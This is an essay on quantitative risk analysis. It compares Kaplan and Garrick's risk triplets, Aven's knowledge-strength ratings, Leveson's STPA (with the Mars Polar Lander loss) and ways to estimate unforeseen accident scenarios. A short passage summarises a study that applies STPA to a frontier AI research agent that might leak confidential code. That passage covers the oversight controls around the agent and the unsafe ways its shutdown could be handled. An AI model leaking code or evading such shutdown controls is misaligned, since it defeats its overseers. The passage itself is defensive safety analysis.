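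A full assessment contains many such numbers. Aven warns that the uncertainties hidden in them could produce a surprise somewhere, though nobody can predict where.

### A gas plant near Stavanger

Aven applied his approach to a plant that the energy company Lyse was building in Tananger, outside Stavanger. The plant would cool natural gas into a liquid, store it in a large tank, and send it out by ship and truck. Some neighbors lived less than a kilometer away, and a ferry terminal was within a few hundred meters. The authorities had approved the plant, but many neighbors opposed it.

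His worked example uses a small event tree with made-up figures. The probability of a gas release in the period studied is 0.005. If gas escapes, it ignites immediately with probability 0.3 and burns as a pool fire that reaches nobody outside the plant. If it does not ignite immediately, it ignites later with probability 0.2. Delayed ignition causes a flash fire with probability 0.4 and otherwise an explosion. The flash fire exposes 50 people and the explosion 100, and a tenth of those exposed die.

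| What follows the release | Calculation | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ignition | 0.005 × 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Delayed ignition, fire | 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.00028 | 5 |
| Delayed ignition, explosion | 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.00042 | 10 |
| No ignition | 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.0028 | 0 |

The probability of any deaths is 0.00028 + 0.00042 = 0.0007, and the expected number of deaths is 0.00028 × 5 + 0.00042 × 10 = 0.0056. Aven predicts, with a probability of 0.9993, that nobody will die.

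Kaplan and Garrick could have drawn up the same table, but Aven also lists the assumptions behind it. These include the tree itself, the number of people nearby, the fraction of them who die, a steady rate of release, and water sprays that protect every vessel and pipe. If a fifth of the exposed people died instead of a tenth, the deaths in the table would double to 10 and 20, but every probability would stay the same.

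One assumption in the actual studies of the plant was much more doubtful. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship hit a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once, presumably from sparks in the collision. According to Aven, J. E. Vinnem, who wrote a textbook on risk management with him, objected that nobody had explained how such cold, heavy gas could ignite in this way. Gas that burns at once cannot drift toward houses, so under this assumption the analysts had no need to study where a cloud might go. They did not test how the results would change if the assumption was wrong.

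In the worked example, if the probability of immediate ignition is 1 instead of 0.3, the probability of any deaths falls from 0.0007 to zero. If it is 0, the probability of any deaths rises to 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001.

Vinnem also compared two assessments of the real plant. The operator made the first before the engineering studies began, and the engineering contractor later updated it using details of the design. The estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times higher in the second.

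An estimate should change when analysts learn what the plant will look like, so the jump alone does not show that the first team did poor work. But the first assessment gave readers no warning that the figure could change so much. According to Aven, the main report of the risk analyses did not mention uncertainty. The operator concluded from the calculated probabilities that the risk was acceptable, and believed that the neighbors would agree once experts informed them.

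### The same plant with probability curves

Aven then reanalyzed the example with Kaplan and Garrick's probability of frequency. Each branch of the tree now has an unknown frequency, and the analyst gives a range for it instead of a single number. All values within each range are equally probable.

| Unknown frequency | Single value before | Range now |
|---|---|---|
| Release (q₀) | 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
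| Immediate ignition (q₁) | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Delayed ignition (q₂) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Fire rather than explosion (q₃) | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The frequency of accidents with at least one death is r = q₀(1 − q₁)q₂. The last frequency, q₃, is not in the formula because the fire and the explosion both kill somebody. Aven used a spreadsheet to draw random values from the ranges and calculate r, and repeated this 1,000 times.

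| Frequency of at least one death (r) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 0.12 |
| 0.04% to 0.07% | 0.44 |
| 0.07% to 0.10% | 0.28 |
| 0.10% to 0.13% | 0.13 |
| 0.13% to 0.16% | 0.03 |

Because Aven treats the ranges as independent, the mean of r is the product of their midpoints, 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0007, the same as before.

Aven recommends the simpler analysis for this plant. The curves are mainly useful for updating the frequencies as new records come in, but the plant's neighbors and owners had to make a decision at a particular time and did not plan to keep updating. He also finds it hard to give the frequencies a meaning, since the analyst has to imagine an endless series of similar plants. He thinks the finished curve is hard to interpret because analysts in practice specify ranges for only a few quantities. A complete analysis would also need a probability curve over every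 possible model, which he considers impossible. He accepts the curves where updating matters, as it often does once a plant is running.

This agrees with the mathematics of the 1981 paper, since anyone who makes a single choice by expected utility needs only the mean curve. Unlike the single figure, the curve still shows the neighbors that r could be more than twice as high as 0.0007, or only about a quarter as high. But all 1,000 calculations use the same tree, number of people and fraction of deaths, so if gas can spread in a way that the tree leaves out, all the results are wrong.

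### Rating the strength of knowledge

If K matters this much, analysts need a way to report how good it is. In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven propose that analysts list the doubtful points in an assessment and rate each one.

| | Significant uncertainty (any one of these) | Minor uncertainty (all of these) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena | Poorly understood, or no model predicts them well | Well understood, with accurate models |
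| Assumptions | Strong simplifications | Very reasonable |
| Data | Missing or unreliable | Plentiful and reliable |
| Experts | Disagree | Broadly agree |

Anything in between counts as moderate. The analysts then rate the sensitivity of the result, which is significant if a small change in the uncertain quantity would alter the conclusion and minor if only an unrealistically large change would. A point that is very uncertain but hardly affects the result needs little attention.

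Their example is the risk of an explosion in a compressor module on an offshore platform. The analysts use a crude model of how leaking gas spreads because they lack the time or means for a better one. They also assume an average number of people in the area. Suppose the average is two (an invented figure), but the area is usually empty and holds 20 people during repairs. An explosion would then kill either nobody or far more than two.

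Flage and Aven insist that the probability of ignition only states what the analysts believe given their background knowledge K, so it is not itself uncertain. The analysts are uncertain about where the gas will go. Kaplan and Garrick apply uncertainty to an unknown frequency, whereas Flage and Aven apply it to events and quantities that somebody could in principle observe.

In later versions, the knowledge is rated strong, moderate or weak. In his 2019 talk, Aven added a fifth criterion, how thoroughly anyone has examined the knowledge. He also suggested checks for analysts, such as assessing the risk that each assumption fails, reviewing events they had dismissed as too improbable, and asking outsiders to look for gaps. He would call a food safe only if the probability of harm is small and the knowledge behind that probability is strong.

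The ratings can change which safety measures look worthwhile. Better research on how gas spreads may leave the calculated number of deaths unchanged, so a manager who looks only at that number will see no benefit. Flage and Aven hold that reducing uncertainty can still reduce the risk.

However, Flage and Aven give no rule for combining the ratings with the probabilities. One design might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, based on strong knowledge, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, based on weak knowledge. They leave the choice between the two to the decision maker's overall judgment. The ratings are also judgments. The teams that studied the ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project differed by factors of thousands in some of their frequencies, and there is little reason to expect they would have agreed on which assumptions were "very reasonable".

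Aven argues for showing the ratings anyway, partly because people with a stake in a decision may not be satisfied with probabilities that express the analysts' own judgments, as he says in ASIS International's *Refining Risk Management* (2011). This fits the neighbors in Tananger, who had not chosen the analysts and had no particular reason to share their beliefs.

### The Society for Risk Analysis and ISO

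The Society for Risk Analysis's first committee on the meaning of "risk" gave up after four years. The society tried again in 2014 with a group of eleven experts led by Aven, which decided that agreeing on a single definition was unrealistic. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives seven definitions. One is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and another is the consequences of an activity and the associated uncertainties, which is essentially (A, C, U).

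Aven and colleagues list ways of measuring or describing risk separately, including expected loss, Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and Aven's own triplet (C′, Q, K). C′ is the consequences that the analysts chose to look at, Q is a measure of uncertainty, usually a probability, and K is again the background knowledge. They write that none of these "can be viewed as risk itself". Kaplan and Garrick had written that the set of triplets is the risk, so the glossary keeps their formula but only as a way of measuring or describing risk. Since Aven led the group, the glossary is not independent support for his view, though the group revised its drafts after comments from other professionals.

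The prime mark in C′ matters because the analyst chooses which consequences to count, and that choice can greatly change the result. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues compare deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 with the number in earlier years. They count 534 additional deaths after one month and 1,654 after six, because people kept dying as a result of failed infrastructure. A report of "expected deaths from hurricanes" is therefore incomplete without the cutoff, which in this case changes the count roughly threefold.

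The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Aven finds this too vague. He asks whether risk is the effect of uncertainty, and whether there would be no risk if nobody had defined objectives. In *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, Aven (2011) also criticizes the rest of ISO's vocabulary. In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, Aven and Ylönen (2019) observe that such standards are gaining influence despite strong criticism of their quality.

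The complaint about objectives is fair when a project affects outsiders. The neighbors of the gas plant were at risk whatever objectives Lyse had written down. The complaint is weaker within a company, which usually has objectives, and ISO's *Risk management* (2022), a vocabulary standard, is mainly about the risks that organizations face. The standard also allows specialists to replace its terms with their own. In practice, ISO's definition is not far from the older ones. In a note that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, ISO accepts that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and their likelihood.

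### What remains in dispute

A defender of the 1981 paper can reply that much of Aven's position is already in it. Kaplan and Garrick begin with "risk = uncertainty + damage", and Logan and colleagues, Aven among them, describe the later definition as an extension of that idea. Kaplan and Garrick also make every probability depend on evidence. They quote Jaynes's statement that a probability depends on everything else one is taking into account, and they write the curve for the turbine as p(φ | E), where E is the evidence. Some people say they have too little data to use probability. Kaplan and Garrick answer that when data are scarce "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

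They could also say that Aven's diving analyst used the wrong format. Suppose that 1,000 divers each have an independent 1% chance of falling ill. About 10 will fall ill, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Now suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the work does hidden damage that makes half of the divers ill, and that otherwise it is harmless. Each diver's chance is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, but 500 divers may now fall ill together. A single probability doesn't distinguish these two situations, but a probability curve over the fraction of divers who fall ill would.

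The same method works for a stated assumption. Suppose the leak probability on the oil installation is 0.1 if the maintenance program works and 0.6 if it fails, and the managers put the probability of failure at 0.25 (the 0.6 and 0.25 are invented). The probability of a leak is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225. Aven accepts this calculation and agrees that analysts can weight the results of two rival models in the same way. He objects that the process never ends. The 0.25 also depends on background knowledge, and an analyst who adds a curve to express uncertainty about it will need further assumptions to draw that curve.

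He also rejects attempts to put a number on the error of the model as a whole. He says that analysts should improve the model if it is not good enough, and that once they accept it, the results are conditional on it. This is a weak point in his position. Analysts often have to use a model that they know is crude and have no time to improve, as in Flage and Aven's own example of the compressor module. Past assessments can provide evidence about how large such errors tend to be. If early estimates for many gas plants had later moved by factors of 10 or 50, an analyst with a new early estimate would have good reason to draw a much wider curve. Kaplan and Garrick could treat that record as evidence like any other.

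But this requires a record of similar assessments. The diving analyst of the 1970s could have drawn a wide curve, but had no evidence to show whether the chance of hidden damage was 2%, 20% or one in a million. The width of the curve would then be as much a guess as the single number was, and a reader could not tell that from the curve. A note that the knowledge is weak would be more informative. The 1981 definition allows analysts to attach such a note, but the set of triplets does not require one.

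A rating cannot replace the curve, because analysts cannot calculate with ratings. They can combine the probability curves for the release and the ignition into a curve for deaths, but they have no way to combine "strong" knowledge of one with "weak" knowledge of the other. A regulator who has to compare the plant's risk with a numerical limit will still need the probabilities, and will have to decide how far to trust them.

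## The view that accidents need not be chains of failures

Aven accepts event trees but asks how far to trust the numbers on them. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the trees themselves. In her view, engineers who draw them look for parts that break, while many modern accidents happen in systems whose parts all work as designed. In her lecture slides *System Safety*, she calls these component interaction accidents, as distinct from component failure accidents.

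Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The devices and the ferries all worked properly, but the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

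A Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow an aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they would deploy as usual and quickly increased engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

Leveson traces the problem to the habit of splitting a system into parts, analyzing each one, and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. She thinks these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, but that software has made them much less reliable. Even a simple part can behave differently in a new setting. At the University of Graz in Austria,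 the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not. Without feeling the dip, pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals would not have corrected the excessive braking, so the better solution was to add the missing movement to the software.

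### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is a model of how accidents happen. She presented it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, where she argues that new technology is changing the causes of accidents and that engineers need new ways to explain them.

In STAMP, a controller is meant to keep a process within safety constraints by sending it commands and receiving feedback about the results. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Inspecting aircraft one at a time cannot verify this distance, because it exists only between aircraft. A controller can also be a computer program, a manager or a government regulator. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. This can happen because a part breaks, but also because a signal is missing or a requirement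 is badly written.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to find out why. The lander had sent no data during its descent, but JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt that early shutdown of the descent engines was the probable cause.

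Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The lander might tip over unless its engines stopped within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, so the software would shut them down as soon as any one sensor signaled contact. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and JPL knew from tests that the unfolding could make the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and did not clear that record when the signal stopped. At 40 meters it began to act on the record, so it would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

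Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, given that the sensors behaved as expected, the engines responded to the command, and the program ran as written. They say the software requirements did not mention the false signals. JPL's account differs slightly in that the software was supposed to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not describe them specifically, and the programmers did not account for them properly. Whether the software met its specification therefore depends on whether it is judged against the general requirement or the details the programmers received.

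### The steps of STPA

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she explains at length in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. The lander example illustrates its four steps.

The analysts first list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, such as the loss of the mission. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment, such as "the lander strikes the ground too fast". Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the lander must not strike the ground too fast".

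The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process. Here the flight software controls the engines, and the radar and leg sensors give it feedback.

In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "shut down the descent engines", these are:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Result |
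|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engines keep running after touchdown | The lander tips over |
| Given when it should not be | The engines stop in mid-air | The lander crashes |
| Given at the wrong time | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| Applied for the wrong duration | Does not apply, since the command is given once | None |

In the last step, the analysts look for causal scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command or keep a correct command from taking effect. To explain an engine shutdown in mid-air, they would have to ask what could make the software record a touchdown that had not happened. Engineers who had tested the legs already knew of one cause. The analysts can ask this question without assuming that anything is broken.

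### Whether an event tree could have held it

A defender of the triplets can accept almost all of this. Kaplan defines a scenario as any departure of the system from its planned path, so a scenario doesn't require a part to fail. The plan for the lander was to keep the engines running until touchdown, so stopping them at 40 meters is a scenario. According to *STPA Primer*, STPA has the same goal as any other hazard analysis, which is to identify scenarios that lead to hazards and so to losses. STPA could therefore help to identify the scenarios in the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's table.

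The event tree is easy to draw once someone knows what to put in it. It starts when the legs unfold. The first fork is whether a false signal lasts for two readings. In JPL's tests, the average length of the false signal ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. For a 15-millisecond signal, it depends on when the readings fall, and the chance is (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5. If all three legs gave independent signals of that length, the chance that at least one covered two readings would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. The second fork is whether the software keeps the false record until the lander reaches 40 meters, in which case the engines stop.

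The tree works only if the analyst treats the contents of the computer's memory as part of the system's state. Between 1,500 and 40 meters, the only departure from the plan was one wrong value in memory, so an analyst who tracked only the lander's speed and position would have seen nothing wrong until the engines stopped.

Engineers using a fault tree found the scenario before the landing. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to check the lander. Their fault tree for the descent and landing included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts had no remaining concerns. But nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration, so the error went undetected.

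The experts identified the cause of the lander accident and then wrongly dismissed it. This is a serious problem for Leveson and Thomas, who use the lander as an example of an accident whose causes such methods "cannot identify". STPA would have led to the same question about the software, and somebody would still have had to read the code or run a proper test to answer it.

After the loss, investigators used another fault tree to look for possible causes, and with it they found a separate error in the same spacecraft's software. If the radio receiver failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to a backup, but it could switch only after a command arrived through the broken receiver. Earlier reviews and tests had missed this error. JPL recommended that future projects consider drawing a fault tree before they plan their tests.

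### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods such as fault trees, event trees, and failure modes and effects analysis. They write that in every case STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts' knowledge, and only STPA found its cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

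These strong claims come from people who developed and teach the method. The handbook cites talks at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA as support, but it does not give the number of scenarios found, the hours spent, or the experience of the analysts. Counting scenarios is a poor test, because analysts can get a longer list by dividing one scenario into ten. The tests with a hidden accident are better evidence, because there was a known answer to find. Even in those tests, an STPA team might beat a fault-tree team mainly because its analysts are more skilled.

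Leveson and Thomas also argue that STPA necessarily covers the older methods' results, because chains of failures are a special case of the STAMP model. This means STPA can include those scenarios, but a particular team may still miss them.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but it does not show what the same engineers would have found with a fault tree.

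Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He argues that the companies building these models rely on workshops and expert discussion to find hazards, and do not describe a systematic method. He analyzes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. The control structure includes the agent, the programs and people that check its work, and the teams that run the system. This lets the analyst study how the safeguards interact without knowing how the model works internally, which nobody understands well.

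One of the commands Mylius examined was the order to shut the agent down. The responsible team could fail to give it, give it when nothing was wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off for too long. He found several unsafe versions of each command and traced the causes of four of them. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggests using it alongside tests of what models can do.

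The study shows that STPA can be applied to such a system. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods, because no second team analyzed the same system with another method. Mylius also started from an existing description of the threat that already listed 18 hazards, and he followed only one of them through the analysis.

### What is missing without likelihoods

STPA assigns no likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can calculate the probability of a chain of failures only if the failures are stochastic, meaning that they follow a statistical pattern. They say that software and people do not meet this condition. Their definition of a hazard also leaves out the likelihood of unfavorable conditions outside the system. A release of radioactive material is a hazard whichever way the wind is blowing, because engineers can control the release but not the wind.

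Analysts can still rank the results of STPA by the losses they lead to, so that deaths come before delays, but the ranking does not help them choose between two routes to the same loss. Suppose the lander's engineers had required four positive readings in a row instead of two. False signals shorter than 30 milliseconds could no longer have stopped the engines. But after a real touchdown, the four readings would have taken between 30 and 40 milliseconds, most of the 50 allowed. STPA would have listed both dangers, that a false signal could stop the engines and that a late shutdown could tip the lander over. To decide whether the change was worthwhile, the engineers would also have needed to know how often false signals last longer than 30 milliseconds, and how often the extra delay would tip the lander over.

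The engineers would have done better to clear the false record, as the team working on the next Mars lander did by adding one line of code. Hazards that are so easy to remove don't need to be ranked, which is the best argument for Leveson's approach early in a design, when many fixes are still easy. Trade-offs are harder to avoid later. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list STPA among the tools for building scenarios, but argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. A constraint from STPA could serve as one of these guarantees.

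Kaplan and Garrick would also reject the claim that software cannot have probabilities, since a probability in their sense does not require the software to behave randomly. The lander's program either cleared the false record or did not, but an analyst who had not read the code could still have given a probability for each outcome.

The basis for that probability is less clear. Much of a spacecraft's software is new, so it has no record like those of standard pumps and valves. The six teams that modeled a reactor's digital protection system avoided this problem because the organizers gave them an invented figure for software failure. If asked for a figure after hearing from the contractor, the lander's experts would presumably have given a very low one. A better starting point would be how often flight software that has passed its reviews later turns out to contain a serious error. On this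 one spacecraft, investigators found at least two. That record would justify a much higher probability than the experts' lack of concern implied, although they could not have used it to identify the missing line of code.

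## Whether the list of scenarios can be completed

The experts who checked Mars Polar Lander had thought of a false signal from its legs, but critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* were more worried about accidents that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a critic who accepts every scenario on the list but will never trust the result, because other scenarios may be missing. They agree with the critic about risk analysis but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors.

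### The extra row

To complete the list, Kaplan and Garrick add row N + 1 to the table of triplets and call it the "other" category. By definition, it contains every scenario that the first N rows leave out, so the list is logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick but think it is slightly more than one, because people can stop asking "what about the things you have not thought of?" and ask what probability belongs in the extra row.

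There is always some evidence about the probability of the "other" category. Nothing in that category has happened yet at any plant, or the analysts would have listed it separately. Kaplan and Garrick propose applying Bayes' theorem to this fact, as they do to the record of turbine trips.

They do not work out a number, but the calculation is short. An analyst who wants a starting curve that assumes very little can use the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. For a frequency of this kind it is a gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of zero. A record of no events in T years leaves the shape at 0.5 and raises the rate to T, which gives:

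mean = 0.5 / T

95th percentile ≈ 1.92 / T

After 10,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident, the mean estimate of the frequency of such accidents is 0.00005 per reactor-year, or one in 20,000 reactor-years. The analyst can be 95% confident that the frequency is below 0.00019 per reactor-year, or about one in 5,200 reactor-years.

Those figures are less comforting than they look. Rasmussen also estimated that core melts from all his listed scenarios together would occur once in 20,000 years, so if the extra row stands for unlisted core melts, it doubles the total. In 1975 his team had data from about 200 reactor-years, which would have given the extra row a mean of 0.0025 per year, 50 times the frequency of everything on the list. Bringing the mean down to one in a million would take 500,000 reactor-years. Analysts draw fault trees because the operating record is too short to reveal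 rare accidents directly, but that record is their only evidence for the extra row.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst starts by treating all frequencies as equally probable, the shape is 1 instead of 0.5, the mean is 1/T, and the 95th percentile is about 3/T. An analyst with a good reason to expect few surprises could choose a prior that favors much lower frequencies. The *Reactor Safety Study* offered such a reason when it argued that engineers know the processes that can melt fuel. But the low estimate then rests mostly on this physical argument, and anyone who doubts the argument will not accept the estimate.

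### A count that cannot rise

Suppose that plants of some kind have run for a total of 100 years and have had four accidents, none of which the analysts had foreseen. After each accident, the analysts added a row for it to the list. This leaves no accidents in the "other" category, so the formula gives that category a mean frequency of 0.005 per year, the same as if there had never been an accident, even though unforeseen accidents have happened on average once every 25 years.

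Bayes' theorem shows the error, because evidence can change a curve only if it is more probable at some frequencies than at others. If the analysts move every surprise onto the list, they will report zero events in the "other" category whether surprises are common or rare. That report has probability 1 at every frequency, so updating on it multiplies the curve by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the scenarios missing from the list have not happened. This is evidence that each one is rare, because a scenario that happened every year would already be on the list. It is much weaker evidence that they are rare as a group. If there were 5,000 unlisted scenarios, each with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, one of them would happen about every 20 years, and it would almost always be one that had not happened before.

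Analysts can fix this by freezing the list at a certain date and counting the later accidents that were not on it. With k such accidents in T years, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean rate of (k + 0.5)/T. If the analysts in the example had frozen their first list, the four unlisted accidents would give 4.5/100, or 0.045 per year, which is nine times the earlier figure. Analysts can still add rows to the list they use for running the plant, as long as they keep the frozen list for this count.

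### Reactors since 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study* can serve as a fixed list of scenarios, because engineers have compared it with later accidents. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett count three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide through 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate Rasmussen's team had estimated.

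They judge that two of the three fell outside the study's scenarios. At Three Mile Island, the control room instruments were inadequate for diagnosing the problem, and the study's estimate of the chance that emergency cooling would fail did not account for this. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that assessments at the time did not model. That leaves one accident in about 15,000 years from the known scenarios, which is close to the study's figure.

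With this count, the repaired formula puts the frequency of unlisted core melts at 2.5/15,080, or about one in 6,000 reactor-years, with a 90% interval from one in 26,000 to one in 2,700. The version that adds every surprise to the list would give one in 30,000. So Rasmussen's team seem to have been about right on the accidents they listed, but the accidents they missed occurred at roughly three times the rate they had estimated for all core melts.

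Three accidents are a small sample, though. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more in that time. The comparison is also imprecise, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite. Benjamin and colleagues add that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the study's estimate. They conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted. The upper figure is hard to defend, because a period chosen to end soon after the second accident will always show a high rate. However, they count Fukushima as one accident although three reactor cores melted there. Counting cores gives five in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 3,000.

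Fukushima also shows how hard it is to score a list of scenarios that was fixed in advance. Benjamin and colleagues treat the accident as a known risk but mention that others would call it underappreciated. The plant's owner had listed station blackouts, but not a tsunami that would disable several reactors at once. Fukushima therefore counts as foreseen if the list has a single entry for station blackout, but not if it has separate entries for particular causes of a blackout.

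Broader rows therefore make a list look more complete without making it more accurate. Analysts can estimate a broad row's frequency only from the causes they have thought of. If they forget a cause, their estimate will be too low, whereas a finer list would be missing a row.

### How bad, and compared with what

Kaplan and Garrick explain how to find the frequency of the "other" category but say nothing about its consequence. Every row of the table needs a consequence, and without one the analyst cannot sort this extra row by damage or add it to the risk curve.

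The omission can matter more than the frequency. The warehouse with leaks and fires had an expected loss of 450 dollars a year. Suppose its owner adds an "other" row with a frequency of 0.00005 per year. If the unknown accident would cost 10,000 dollars, the row adds 50 cents a year. If it would wreck the neighborhood and cost 100 million dollars, the row adds 5,000 dollars a year, more than ten times the expected loss from the rest of the table. The owner cannot use the operating record to choose between these figures, because it contains no costs for an accident that has never happened.

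An analyst can sometimes use physical limits to put a maximum on the damage from an accident that nobody has described. A reactor, for example, cannot release more radioactivity than it contains. A cautious analyst could enter that maximum as the consequence of the extra row, which would probably overstate the risk from such accidents but would not omit it. Many activities have no such maximum, or have one too high to be useful for making a decision.

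The years in the formula also have to come from systems like the one being assessed, which is difficult because a new design has no record of its own and even a familiar system can change. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the Space Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. Many more pieces of debris then struck the spacecraft, and the probability of losing the crew rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Nobody had expected the change to matter, and dozens of earlier flights with the old foam were poor evidence about the new one.

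Kaplan and Garrick also reply to the critic that if a country does not build reactors, it will get its electricity another way, and an analysis of that alternative will be incomplete too. They conclude that incompleteness cannot count against any one option, since it applies to all of them.

The problem of unlisted scenarios applies to every technology, but not equally. By Kaplan and Garrick's own method, the "other" category would have a mean frequency of 0.0025 per year for a technology with 200 years of accumulated operation, and 0.000005 per year, 500 times lower, for one with 100,000 years. The possible damage can differ just as much. Kaplan and Garrick are right that the critic has to examine the alternatives before rejecting reactors, but the critic may still find that one option is more likely than another to have a disastrous scenario missing from its list.

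Long experience with a technology does not guarantee a complete list either. Coal was the obvious alternative to nuclear power in the 1970s, and people had burned it for centuries. The record of mine collapses and boiler explosions was very long, but it could not have revealed that the carbon dioxide from coal would warm the climate.

### A "true" set of scenarios

In his 1996 talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, Kaplan still defined risk as the complete set of triplets, which he marked with a small c after the curly brackets. He explained that we want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Even this weaker requirement is hard to check, because an analyst can't judge whether a missing scenario is important without having thought of it.

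He returned to the problem with Garrick and the systems engineer Yacov Haimes, who had developed hierarchical holographic modeling. In this method, analysts describe a system from several points of view, such as its equipment, management and legal setting, and break each view down into parts. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different lists for the same problem. They find this awkward for a definition that makes the list part of the risk, though they don't regard it as a practical problem. Taken literally, the 1981 definition means that two teams with different lists for the same ammonia store have found two different risks.

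They solve this by removing the particular list from the definition. Each problem has its own "true" set of scenarios, which does not depend on anyone's method, and every actual list approximates that set.

This resolves the difficulty, because two teams can describe the same risk, one better than the other, and an analyst who discovers a missing scenario improves the description without changing the risk. Most engineers also talk this way. When reviewers found the missing path through the pump seals at Zion, nobody would have said that the discovery made the plant riskier.

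In the 1981 paper, Kaplan and Garrick denied that there is any absolute risk apart from what some observer perceives. The 2001 paper can be reconciled with this if only the scenarios are independent of the observer. A snake in a mailbox is there whoever is looking, but the probability of a bite depends on what each person knows. On this reading, the 2001 paper treats the scenario in each triplet as a fact about the world and the likelihood as a state of knowledge.

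But the refinement does not help anyone find the missing scenarios or estimate how many there are. It redefines the "other" category as the difference between the true set of scenarios and the list. The analyst knows no more about that category than before, so the critic's objection still stands.

A companion chapter, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), offers a way to reach a complete set. It treats the whole diagram as the as-planned scenario. Each box stands for things that must happen for the plan to succeed, so it also stands for all the scenarios in which one of those things does not happen. Together, these scenarios cover every way the plan can fail.

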